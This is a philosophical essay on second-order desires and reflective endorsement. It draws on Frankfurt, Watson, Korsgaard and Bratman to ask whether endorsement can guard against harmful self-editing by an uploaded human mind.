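# Second-order desires and reflective endorsement as a check on self-modification

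## Desires about desires, and minds that can edit them

A second-order desire is a desire about a desire. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire for the craving to stop. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have used this distinction to explain what makes a desire a person's own rather than something that merely happens inside them. On one family of views, a desire is yours if you approve of it when you think it over. This approval is usually called reflective endorsement.

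Changing a desire is slow for humans and often fails. A mind running on a computer might find it much easier. If it could rewrite the mechanisms that produce its desires, it would need a way to tell improvements from damage. Reflective endorsement suggests a simple rule, that the mind should make only the changes it endorses. How well this rule protects anyone depends on what endorsement consists of.

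### Frankfurt's account of the will

The best-known account of what separates persons from other creatures comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Animals have desires too, and some even seem to deliberate before they act. But it seemed to Frankfurt that only humans can want to have different desires.

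His first example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug. He wants to feel a real pull towards taking it, not just the sensations that come with craving. Yet he may have no wish to take the drug, and he may sensibly make sure he can't get any once the craving starts.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. To distinguish the two, Frankfurt defined a person's "will" narrowly as the desire that moves them all the way to action, or would do so if they acted. A desire that only inclines them doesn't qualify, and neither does a settled intention, since a stronger desire can defeat it when the time comes to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his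 work has a second-order volition, which is satisfied only if that desire moves him when he sits down at his desk. The physician has a second-order desire but no corresponding second-order volition.

Frankfurt thought that nobody counts as a person without second-order volitions. He called a creature that has desires but lacks these volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

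Three imaginary drug addicts carry most of the argument. All of them have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he also has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain be his will. Frankfurt argued that in forming this volition, the addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

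The wanton addict may feel the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which should prevail, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would try to renew it. He couldn't stop if he tried, so his will is not free, but Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible. His craving moves him because of the addiction and also because he wants it to.

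That odd verdict rests on an analogy. Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what you want, and freedom of the will is likewise the freedom to have the will you want. Someone who has lost the ability to act but hasn't noticed may still have a perfectly free will, while an animal that can run wherever it likes has none. A match between a person's will and their second-order volitions isn't enough for a free will if it comes about only by luck. Frankfurt added that some people bring the two into line easily and others have to struggle.

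Second-order volitions involve less than words such as "higher" might suggest. Frankfurt explains in a footnote that they evaluate a person's desires only in the sense that they are preferences. They need not be moral, and someone may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. Reflective endorsement is narrower, since it requires that the person has at least considered the matter.

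### Uploads and edits

An upload is a person whose mind runs as a computer emulation of their brain. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes making one by scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model of how the brain's activity changes over time, and running that model. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three methods. A destructive method might freeze the brain and record it layer by layer. In a gradual one, tiny devices would learn the behaviour of single neurons and then replace them. A nondestructive scan would leave the original brain working, so there would be two candidates for being the original person.

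Chalmers thinks that an accurate upload would almost certainly be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person who was scanned. The puzzle about editing arises in either case, as long as the upload has desires and some attitude towards them.

No human upload exists. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and that nobody can yet reliably infer what neural tissue does from its structure. The fruit fly's wiring diagram is complete, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

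Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation reproduces the causes inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour, so it would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, an imitation of a heavy drinker can talk convincingly about wanting a drink without containing the mechanism that made the drinker want one. A faithful emulation contains that mechanism, and somebody could alter it.

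An edit is a direct change to the machinery that produces a desire or attitude. Habit, therapy and persuasion also change the brain, but they work through what a person does, undergoes or comes to believe, and they usually take time. According to the introduction to a *Neuroethics* symposium on Focquaert and Schermer's "Moral Enhancement", the two ethicists hold that the contrast between direct and indirect methods matters only as a guide to how actively the person takes part. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for instance, requires effort over a long period.

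As a side effect, that effort requires people to approve of a change repeatedly, where an edit might need their approval only once. A patient who spends a year in therapy has to keep wanting the change all year, and can quit at any point. Human change doesn't always work this way. A religious conversion can happen in an afternoon, and nobody asks small children whether they endorse their upbringing.

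In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), the philosopher Peter Suber examined the ethics of self-modification by artificial persons able to read and revise their own code. He remarked that human beings would face the same questions once their tools were precise enough. He distinguished shallow from deep self-modification. Drinking coffee is shallow because it makes a person a little more alert without changing their deep structure. Deep changes would include making chosen memories permanently impossible to recall, switching off hearing as easily as closing one's eyes, or believing whatever one wishes to believe. Suber declined to say where education and habit fall on this scale, since they can entrench a way of feeling so firmly that no further education will change it, but they cannot change everything that surgery can.

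How deeply a method can change a mind is also separate from how precisely it can do so. Brain surgery is deep but crude, while reprogramming can be just as deep and makes exactly the changes the programmer specifies. That precision doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know which changes to make. Suber expected precise tools to arrive well before the knowledge of how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding them.

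From this he drew a contrast between people and self-editing minds. An alcoholic may want to drink and also want to lose that desire. Knowing what to do is the easier part for her, because programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous have some record of success, but she may lack the willpower to do it every day until it works. A self-editing mind has the opposite difficulty. It may find it extremely hard to work out which changes to its code would reduce the craving. Once it knows, making them is a long clerical job that takes patience but no willpower, provided that it wants to lose the craving more than it wants the drink. Suber suggested that self-editing minds would be much freer than we are if we measure freedom by how easily a being can bring its first-order desires into line with its second-order ones, or, in Frankfurt's terms, have the will it wants.

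The half of the argument about willpower seems to carry over from programs to uploads, and lack of knowledge may be an even worse problem for uploads. Nobody designed the "code" of an emulated brain, and most of it would be an enormous table of unlabeled connections and settings. Whoever builds a working upload will have learned a lot about how neural structure produces neural activity, but that falls short of knowing which connections keep a particular craving going and what else depends on them.

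### The endorsement check

The endorsement check is the rule that a mind edits itself only if its endorsing attitudes approve. "Endorsing attitudes" means whatever in a mind does the approving. On Frankfurt's account these are second-order desires, while other philosophers look to policies, values or judgements. To apply the check, the mind takes a proposed edit and a prediction of its effects, judges the proposal by the endorsing attitudes it has at that moment, and then either makes the edit or rejects it.

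Suppose that Ines drank heavily before her scan, and that her emulation faithfully reproduces the craving. She is an unwilling addict who wants both to drink and to stay sober, and her second-order volition is that the desire to stay sober should be her will. She could delete the craving or weaken it until it never moves her to drink. Either edit would give her the will she wants, so her second-order volition gives her no reason to prefer one. But Ines also hates the craving itself and has a second-order desire not to feel it at all, so she chooses deletion. (Someone in the physician's position, who wanted to know what his patients feel, might well prefer to keep a weak craving.) She reads the prediction that the craving will go and her memories, tastes and friendships will stay, approves, and makes the edit. When someone offers her a drink that evening, she feels no craving.

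The check gives different results when the other two addicts consider the same deletion. The willing addict refuses it and would gladly approve an edit that strengthened his craving. The wanton addict has no second-order volition to endorse the deletion, so a strict reading of the rule forbids it, although a wanton is very unlikely to follow such a rule.

So the check measures how well a change fits the attitudes of the person making it, not whether the change is beneficial. Readers who think that people have the final say over their own character may find this exactly right. Those who hoped the check would protect against self-harm will be less happy that the willing addict passes it.

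Reflective endorsement also doesn't depend on other people's interests. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an uploaded human as disconnected from humanity and very powerful, through fast and self-modified thinking. Such a person might wholeheartedly endorse an edit that everyone else had reason to fear. For this reason, Suber treated harm to others as a separate question, and such harm can justify interference even when the person sincerely consents.

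An endorsement check can also fail when the machine wrongly predicts what an edit will do. Suber imagines a machine that tries to cure its migraines, botches the operation, and can no longer stop bringing them on, although they hurt as much as ever. The machine had approved a cure and never considered this result, which the check could not catch because it can only assess an edit as described.

Ines approved her edit before making it. This is prior endorsement, approval by the mind as it was before the edit. If she looks back a month later and is glad, that is later endorsement, approval by the mind the edit produced. Suber likewise distinguishes prospective from retroactive consent. He relies on the prospective kind because someone who makes another person vile, and also makes the victim enjoy being vile, can count on the victim's consent afterward.

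Let E stand for the endorsing attitudes before an edit and E′ for those after it. Prior endorsement is approval based on E, and later endorsement is approval based on E′. Ines's edit changed only a first-order craving, so E′ is the same as E. If she comes to regret the edit, it must be because she has since learned something, perhaps that the craving was tied to her enjoyment of company. When an edit changes E itself, prior and later endorsement can differ even if the edit's effects were predicted perfectly.

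The endorsement check as stated uses prior endorsement because an edit can make a mind approve of it afterward, but can't change whether the mind approved beforehand. Still, the earlier mind is not always the wiser one. Suber points out that many sane adults have become something their younger selves would have deplored, and are content with how they turned out. A mind that always gave its earlier self a veto would prevent that sort of growth as well as harmful changes.

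Ines's case is easy because she knows which desire she sides with and the edit doesn't change the attitudes she uses to judge it. Without that clear preference, she might have a strong craving and a weak second-order desire to be rid of it, and be able to edit either one. It is then no longer obvious why the second-order desire should prevail, since, as Watson objects, it is only one more desire.

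The other difficulty is that an edit may change the attitudes used to judge later edits. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have effective second-order volitions, and nothing in Frankfurt's account rules this out. Their conditioning took years, but an upload could alter its own endorsing attitudes in a single edit, and would then use the altered attitudes to judge every later proposal.

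## Why a higher-order desire should have authority over a lower one

Suppose Ines had been less sure about deleting her craving. She wants a drink, but she also wants to stay sober. Most of the time she wants the desire for sobriety to win, but on some evenings she wants the craving to win, because she liked the person she was after two glasses. These last two desires are second-order because they are about her other desires, but that doesn't explain why she should side with them.

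### The regress

Watson pressed this point against Frankfurt in his 1975 article "Free Agency". On Frankfurt's account, Ines sides with her desire for sobriety by having a second-order volition in its favour. Watson replied that this volition is itself only a desire, so it adds another competing desire to the conflict without giving any of them a special place. Ines might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, which would make her a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could settle the matter at the second level, but she might be indifferent at the third level too. Wherever she stops, she needs a reason for stopping there rather than one level lower.

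*Frankfurt's concept of identification* (Chen 2024) sets out three options: the series of endorsements never ends, the person cuts it off arbitrarily, or something other than the hierarchy of desires supplies the authority. On the first option nobody would ever act freely, because finite minds can't finish an infinite series. Frankfurt remarked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing the series forever, so an upload that had edited out its fatigue would have to rely on common sense.

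"Authority" can mean two things here, and they are easy to confuse. We might be asking what makes a desire Ines's own, so that when it moves her, she acts rather than being pushed around by something inside her. Or we might be asking whether the desire is good. People can fully endorse a bad desire, so explaining what makes a desire someone's own may not tell us whether it is good.

Several philosophers have proposed points at which the series of higher-order desires can stop. A mind that can modify itself might be able to fake each of them by producing the state that confers authority without whatever made that state worth trusting. Some would be much harder to fake than others.

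### Commitment and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971 and thought a person could end the series of higher-order desires without arbitrariness by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire. Suppose the man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has no reservations or conflict about it. If a friend asks whether he also wants to want to want this, he can fairly answer that the question doesn't arise. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we describe this as an endless series of confirming desires or say there is no longer any point in asking about them.

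Watson thought that appealing to decisive commitment didn't solve the problem. If such a commitment just means that the person refuses to hear further questions, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If it means more, the desire gets its standing from the commitment, which is different from a second-order desire. Watson thought that people usually commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as staying sober, without first surveying their desires. In his view, they ask what is most worth doing, sometimes settle on something they hadn't wanted until then, and form second-order volitions as a result.

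A decisive commitment is easy to fake. Ines can stop asking questions without an edit, and if one doubt keeps coming back, she could remove it. Because Frankfurt allowed that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, his 1971 account gives no grounds for calling her commitment defective.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just because it is higher-order. He also pointed out that a person's second-order volitions may conflict with the desire that moves them, and may also conflict with one another. In his view, a person has authority over their own desires when they are wholehearted, meaning that they endorse a desire without reservation and without conflict among their higher-order attitudes.

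Frankfurt used a comparison with arithmetic to show that stopping at this point isn't arbitrary. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reconstructs the comparison. Someone checking a calculation could go on checking forever. But once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a conflict, they can adopt the answer, confident that any accurate check would confirm it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a slightly different reading, in which the person only has to decide that further checking isn't warranted and need not judge that no conflict will ever turn up.

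The comparison is weak because a sum has a correct answer that repeated checks give evidence about, while it is unclear what a third-order desire would be evidence about. Frankfurt's later lectures suggest a reply. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argued that nothing is important in itself, and that someone wondering what they should care about has to start from the factual question of what they already care about. People can be wrong about that. So perhaps Ines, when she reflects, is checking whether she really cares about sobriety, and gets the same answer each time. But she can also edit what she cares about, so she could make it match an answer she had already chosen.

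Frankfurt admitted that even wholehearted decisions are partly arbitrary. Chen uses this admission to build a counterexample in which an agent reflects on a desire, has no doubts, and endorses it completely, but when asked why, can only answer that he feels like it. His endorsement is as arbitrary as a die roll. In 2002 Frankfurt allowed that a person may identify with a desire "for no reason at all", so this agent seems to count as identifying with his.

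Chen also thinks that requiring wholeheartedness is too strict. Two dieters, Joe and Jones, both judge it better not to drink cola, and both want some. Jones usually follows this judgement and Joe usually doesn't. It would be odd to deny that Jones acts freely when he doesn't drink the cola, just because he still wants it. Chen therefore proposes a weaker kind of identification, in which a person can endorse a desire while some conflict remains. Requiring wholeheartedness would also create a problem for an endorsement check, because a rule that blocks every edit a mind has doubts about gives the mind a motive to get rid of its doubts.

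Another objection, from the philosopher David Velleman, is that Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict is close to what made one of Sigmund Freud's patients ill. The remedy is to side with one attitude and treat the other as an outlaw. The patient, known as the Rat Man, both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged his love and repressed his hatred, so the two feelings never mixed and kept pulling him in opposite directions. As Peeters reports, Frankfurt answered that repression hides a feeling in the unconscious, whereas someone can reject a feeling and remain fully aware of it.

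A self-editing mind could avoid this dispute. If the Rat Man had been able to delete his hatred, it would no longer have pulled at him. But deletion is also the obvious way to fake wholeheartedness, because removing one side of a conflict leaves the other unopposed. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that an agent can also reach harmony by revising her second-order volitions to fit her first-order desires, instead of the reverse. Humans already change how they see themselves quite readily to escape this kind of conflict.

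I think we can rely only partly on the endorsement check to catch the trick of deleting one side of a conflict. The argument for relying on it is that the deletion is itself an edit, so the desire facing deletion should count against it.

People who are torn about a question often want, without reservation, the conflict to end. Ines could fully approve an edit that removes whichever of her conflicting desires a coin toss picks. She would then be wholehearted about drinking or about sobriety, but chance would have determined which. She might also lose a useful warning sign. Frankfurt compared unwelcome impulses to muscle spasms, which can be symptoms of a hidden condition, and deleting an impulse may leave that condition in place.

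### Satisfaction and what a person cannot help caring about

A decision is an odd place for the series to stop, because people can be dissatisfied with their decisions. Ines might decide for sobriety and find that she doesn't endorse the decision. The political theorist Rostbøll credits this point in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) to Michael Bratman, whose own answer to the regress relies on long-standing policies. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replaced the act of deciding with a state he called satisfaction.

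A person is satisfied with a desire, in this sense, when they have no active interest in changing it. This requires no particular belief, feeling or intention. They need not think that things are satisfactory, and may know of an improvement that would require no sacrifice and not care. The definition is deliberately minimal because if satisfaction were a further attitude, someone could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and the regress would start again.

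Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person closely resembles the wanton, whom Frankfurt had defined as someone who doesn't care about his will. Frankfurt tried to rule out this resemblance by requiring that the absence of restlessness come from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition, and be "neither deliberately contrived nor wantonly unselfconscious". But it is hard to see how anyone can evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it. If satisfaction includes a stance, we can ask what supports that stance. If it doesn't, satisfaction is difficult to distinguish from wantonness.

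Peeters, drawing on Velleman, adds that someone might have no interest in change because they are depressed or bored. Frankfurt seems to have accepted at least part of this, since he said in his later lectures that people consent to their desires "whether with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation".

Satisfaction may be the easiest state on the list to produce by accident. Ines might delete her chronic restlessness because it is unpleasant, just as people treat anxiety, without intending to influence her later choices. From then on, any higher-order desire she had would count as authoritative, because she would feel no restlessness about it.

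The phrase "deliberately contrived" may not rule this out, since it may mean only that satisfaction isn't something a person does. If Frankfurt meant to exclude satisfaction with the wrong sort of cause, he would have to consider how the state came about, which he refused to do elsewhere. He held that what counts is a person's current effort to manage themselves, however they got there, and he described the unity of a free will as "purely structural". The result of a structural test of ownership depends only on how a mind's attitudes fit together now. It is therefore the same for calm that someone reached through years of reflection and calm that they installed this morning, provided that the attitudes fit together in the same way.

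By the time of these lectures, Frankfurt had added a different kind of foundation. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* suggests that he brought in love partly because the hierarchy of desires left the will indeterminate. There are things we can't help caring about, such as staying alive, avoiding endless pain, and the people we love. Our caring about them gives us reasons rather than resting on prior ones, and we can't start or stop it just by deciding to. In Frankfurt's view, norms bind us because their source lies "outside the scope of our voluntary control", and this is the only objectivity they have.

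That is an awkward foundation for a mind that can control what it loves. Frankfurt granted that people can sometimes encourage or discourage love through precautions and therapies, but such a mind would have much more control than they do.

He also described a kind of inability that better tools wouldn't remove. Someone may have the power and skill to do something and still be unable to bring themselves to do it, because it is unthinkable for them. A parent who could delete their love for their child in a second might find that they can't go through with it. This could be a real barrier for an upload, as long as nobody edited the inability itself.

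However, unthinkability can also protect attitudes that aren't admirable. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) discusses Frankfurt's example of Lord Fawn, from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn thinks it would be a good idea to question an estate steward about his fiancée's behaviour, but when he tries, he is so revolted that he can't continue. On Scanlon's reading, Fawn stops because the thought of discussing such an intimate matter with a coarse man of low class strikes him as a compelling reason to stop. The revulsion is thoroughly Fawn's own, but most modern readers would call it snobbery.

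### Values instead of desires

Watson looked for authority outside desire altogether. Following Plato, he held that thinking something good is a different source of motivation from appetite. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something they see no value in, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

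The same difference can affect a person's whole life. One man gives up sex because he thinks celibacy will be more fulfilling, but he still considers this a real loss. Another thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work, so he believes he loses nothing by resisting them. Upbringing can also leave people with motives they don't value. Someone raised to dread divorce may see no justification for staying married.

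Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values are mostly about what to do, so they don't require a hierarchy of desires about desires. They make up the standpoint from which the person judges competing desires, so their authority doesn't depend on being stronger than those desires. Ines can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so if she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left.

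Watson's account explains better than Frankfurt's hierarchy why the endorsing side deserves consideration, since a value includes a view about what is worth doing. It is less successful at explaining what makes a desire a person's own. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt replied that people can identify with a desire without approving of it, and even with one they consider trivial. Someone may spend every weekend on a hobby they consider a waste of time and still fully identify with the desire to do it. Watson also conceded in 1982 that his account, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with attitudes that come from indoctrination. The same problem arises when somebody implants values directly.

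Values would be harder to fake than satisfaction, because Ines has to be willing to defend her values, and they have to fit with her other principles and her beliefs about the world. If she gave herself a single new value, such as the conviction that drunkenness is the best human condition, she would probably notice that it clashed with almost everything else she thought.

Watson observed that a desire can colour someone's judgement, so that they think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. We can recognise these cases because the person judges differently before and after. If an edit made the influence permanent, there would be no later judgement free of it to compare. Ines would then put forward the coloured judgement even in her calmest moments, and she might well find arguments for it.

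### Korsgaard and the test in Hume

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that all obligation comes from reflective endorsement. She began from the fact that self-conscious creatures can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. However strong the desire is, it gives them a reason only if it survives this reflection. She therefore thought of the authority involved as a reflecting mind's authority over its own impulses, not as one desire outranking another.

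She found an earlier version of the idea in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, which traced moral judgements to a moral sense that grows out of sympathy with other people. Near the end of the book, Hume asked whether this moral sense approves of its own origins. He thought it does, because sympathy is the sort of trait we morally admire. Korsgaard read him as adding that virtue doesn't conflict with self-interest either. If we have no moral or self-interested objection to our moral sense, then no part of human nature is left from which to challenge it.

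A faculty can fail this test, even though the test may sound circular. Hume thought the understanding fails it, because when we apply strict reasoning to the reliability of our own reasoning, we become less confident at every step, until no belief remains.

Korsgaard objected that Hume tested general dispositions when he should have tested particular motives. She imagined a lawyer whose client has left a fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. The lawyer may approve of having a sense of justice, since it does so much good overall, and still wonder why they should act on it in this case, when suppressing the new will would do more good. Approving of the disposition doesn't answer that question, so each motive has to pass the test individually.

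Korsgaard argued that people should judge their desires by their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of a certain country. These identities vary from person to person, but she argued that we need them only because we are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. She concluded that anyone who takes their reasons seriously must also value their own humanity, and in the end everyone else's.

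In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso seems to meet Korsgaard's conditions for having an obligation, even when his code requires something hideous. She accepted that his obligation is real in a sense. But she thought that reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until we reach an answer that leaves no further questions, and that the Mafioso would give up his role if he followed it.

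The self-approval test by itself would be easy to fake. Someone whose moral sense came from cruelty and admired it could approve of that origin, and self-approving values cause more trouble when edits come in a series. Korsgaard's full theory adds an argument about humanity. If that argument works, no edit to Ines's desires or values can change its conclusion while she remains able to reflect. She would have to damage her capacity to step back and ask for reasons, which is a much greater loss than deleting some restlessness. Many philosophers doubt the argument, however, especially the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. Without the argument, the theory requires only that no further questions arise, and a mind could meet that requirement by removing whatever makes questions occur to it.

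### Owning a desire and its being good

An example from Scanlon shows that whether an attitude is a person's own is a separate question from whether it is good. A neuroscientist stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people and sees harm to them as something to promote. We learn nothing interesting about the man, since anybody would react the same way. Suppose instead that the change lasts. He becomes angry whenever he sees these people or hears that they are doing well, although on reflection he still believes that his anger is unjustified. Scanlon thinks that the man has become morally worse, just as he would have if the hatred had grown out of some bitter disappointment. On this view, the assessment depends on the content of the attitude, whatever its origin and whether or not he can control it.

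If a neuroscientist makes a man hate certain people and the man rejects this hatred, then on Frankfurt's view it isn't fully his own. The neuroscientist could intervene again to remove his objections. The man would then be satisfied with his hatred, and it would pass the structural test, though the people he hates would be no safer.

Frankfurt might resist putting it this way, because he denied that there is any standard of importance apart from what people care about. Yet he didn't think that inner harmony was enough. Hume had claimed that a person could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being irrational. Frankfurt agreed that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but he called anyone who had it a lunatic with a defect of the will. Such a person may be at peace with himself, but Frankfurt judged him by what nearly all humans can't help caring about, and the person's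 endorsement of his own preference doesn't meet that standard.

A mind needs some answer to the question about ownership before it can run an endorsement check. Without one, it can't tell which of its attitudes count toward endorsement, and Ines's craving could count in favor of an edit that strengthens that craving. Such an answer is enough for someone who only wants Ines to be in charge of her own character.

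If a check is supposed to keep out harmful edits, there must also be some reason to think that the attitudes doing the approving are usually right about what is good. Ines can have such a reason without a finished theory of goodness. She has lived by her values for years, friends have argued with her about them, and she has dropped a few that turned out badly. That is decent evidence, though hardly proof, that her approval is some guide to what is good. But this evidence is about the values she has had all this time. If she uses an edit to replace them, she will have no such record for the new ones, however wholeheartedly she endorses them.

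## Policies and plans over time as the source of endorsement

Ines has lived by her values for years, which is some evidence that they are good ones. The American philosopher Michael Bratman would say those years also help explain why the values are hers. He thinks an attitude has authority because of its role in organising a life over time. If he is right, Ines's values can be her own without a higher-order desire to have them.

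### Plans, policies and reasons

In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency", Bratman (2000) began from the facts that adult humans reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who last through time. His theory relies mostly on planning.

Someone who merely wants a weekend by the sea may also want to stay at home. Deciding to go settles the question, so they start thinking about trains, turn down invitations that clash, and need a special reason to reconsider. Elijah Millgram, reviewing Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, traces this view of plans to the limits of human minds. People can't reconsider everything all the time, and a student who plans to study for the next two hours can stop thinking about the cinema.

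A policy is an open-ended plan to act in a certain way whenever a given kind of situation comes up, such as a plan to have one glass of wine at dinner. Some policies are about deliberation itself. Bratman uses the term "self-governing policy" for a standing intention about which desires to count as reasons and how heavily to weigh them. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives the example of a hiring committee that agrees to give heavy weight to an applicant's research area and to ignore academic rank. A grand title may still impress the members, but they have agreed not to count that in the applicant's favor.

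Bratman explains valuing in the same way. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) points out that people recognise many more goods than they can build a life around. Someone may judge both opera and mountaineering worthwhile yet value only mountaineering. In the basic case, valuing something means having a policy of treating it as a justification in the reasoning that leads to action.

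A self-governing policy is higher-order because it is about desires, but it differs from Frankfurt's second-order desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain rather than on his craving. If he also had a policy of giving the craving no weight, he would have settled that the craving gives him no reason to take the drug, even though it might still overpower him.

### The argument from identity over time

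The English philosopher John Locke held that memory makes an adult the same person as the child they once were. His modern followers count other psychological links too, including the link between forming an intention on Monday and carrying it out on Friday.

On the Lockean view, a person persists over time through psychological links. Bratman adds that long-standing policies do a great deal to create these links, because they last, refer back to earlier decisions and forward to later ones, and coordinate what happens in between. He concludes that such policies have a strong claim to count as the person's own point of view, a standing he calls "agential authority".

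This gives Ines a way to choose between her conflicting second-order desires about drinking. Bratman discusses a diner with a one-glass policy who, halfway through dinner, values a second glass more highly than stopping at one, just this once. The policy better represents where the diner stands, because it organises every evening and the valuation shapes only this one. If Ines has a policy of sobriety, it likewise better represents where she stands.

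Bratman stops the regress by appealing to the policy's function in the person's life, not to a further desire. He also requires that the person be "satisfied" with the policy, meaning that they have no other self-governing policy that conflicts with it. This is stricter than Frankfurt's absence of restlessness. Ines couldn't meet this condition just by deleting an uneasy feeling, but she could meet it by deleting the rival policy.

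It is less clear why holding a life together should give an attitude authority. Millgram complains that Bratman introduces this step with phrases such as "this suggests the conjecture" but never argues for it. A cover holds a book together, for example, but may misdescribe its contents. Millgram also imagines spending his summers planning in detail how he would give money away if he were rich, including by endowing a Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. The fantasy lasts for years, conflicts with nothing, and is one he would probably act on if the money came. Yet he knows that it is a daydream and doesn't express what he really thinks.

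Franklin, in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time*, objects that an unwilling addict's craving also creates Lockean ties. Bratman could reply that a craving merely persists, whereas a policy functions to connect decisions. That helps, but an addiction can thoroughly organise someone's money, friendships and daily timetable. The addict's policy against the craving, rather than a lack of ties, seems to stop it from counting as the addict's own. So continuity may be part of what makes an attitude someone's own, but it can't be all of it.

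### Governing oneself over time

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) asks what it takes for people to govern themselves over a stretch of their lives. At a single moment, people govern themselves if their practical standpoint guides their choice and the choice fits it. This standpoint includes their plans and policies, and it must be coherent enough to determine where they stand. Self-governance over time requires meeting these conditions at each relevant moment.

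Ulysses doesn't meet that requirement. He has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. While they sing, the ropes keep him on course and his own judgement has no effect. Bratman describes this as successful self-management without self-governance. The same would be true of many ways a mind might bind its later self, even prudent ones.

Even a series of self-governed moments isn't enough for self-governance over time. Bratman borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He thinks neither option outweighs the other. Suppose he decides on Monday to stay, then reconsiders on Thursday and decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new. Each choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself on both days. But he has dropped his plan without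 a reason, which Bratman calls shuffling.

The young man keeps some continuity, since both choices might belong to a larger plan to take his duties of loyalty seriously. Similarly, a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because of new information still has her plan to get a law degree, and sticking with criminal law would just be stubborn. But the young man could have kept both his larger plan and his decision to stay, so Bratman thinks that shuffling between choices makes him less self-governing.

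Bratman considers defending this view by saying that plans have the function of settling questions. He concedes that a critic could describe this function more modestly, so that a plan settles a question only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan. He therefore relies on a comparison with people who act together.

When two friends carry a piano upstairs, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention. They adjust to each other and fit their detailed plans together. Each one's intention depends on the other's, they expect to succeed if neither gives up, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman thinks a person can similarly act "together" with themselves at another time. Suppose you decide in the morning how to answer a difficult question at an evening interview. You expect to answer that way because you will still intend to, and you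 wouldn't make the plan if you expected to drop it. In the evening you see yourself as following through, and the details you add fit those you worked out earlier.

The comparison is imperfect because your evening self can affect your morning self only through what the morning self expects. Bratman therefore rejects the suggestion that a person's earlier and later selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self wouldn't be there to respond if the later one broke it. Generations of cathedral builders are a closer match, since later builders can continue the work of earlier ones but can't influence them.

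What a person will later think of her choice also matters. Someone might resolve to have one drink at a party, knowing that once she is there she will think it better to drink more. She will then have to either act against her judgement at the time or break with her plan. Bratman suggests that people who govern themselves over time also care about doing so, and that this concern can be the deciding reason to keep the resolution.

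That concern should not require people to keep every resolution. In a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone earns a large reward by intending to drink a disgusting toxin later, and the reward arrives before the time to drink. Drinking the toxin would then be pointless. Bratman uses anticipated regret to distinguish this case from the partygoer's, since the partygoer would regret giving in, while the person with the toxin would regret drinking it.

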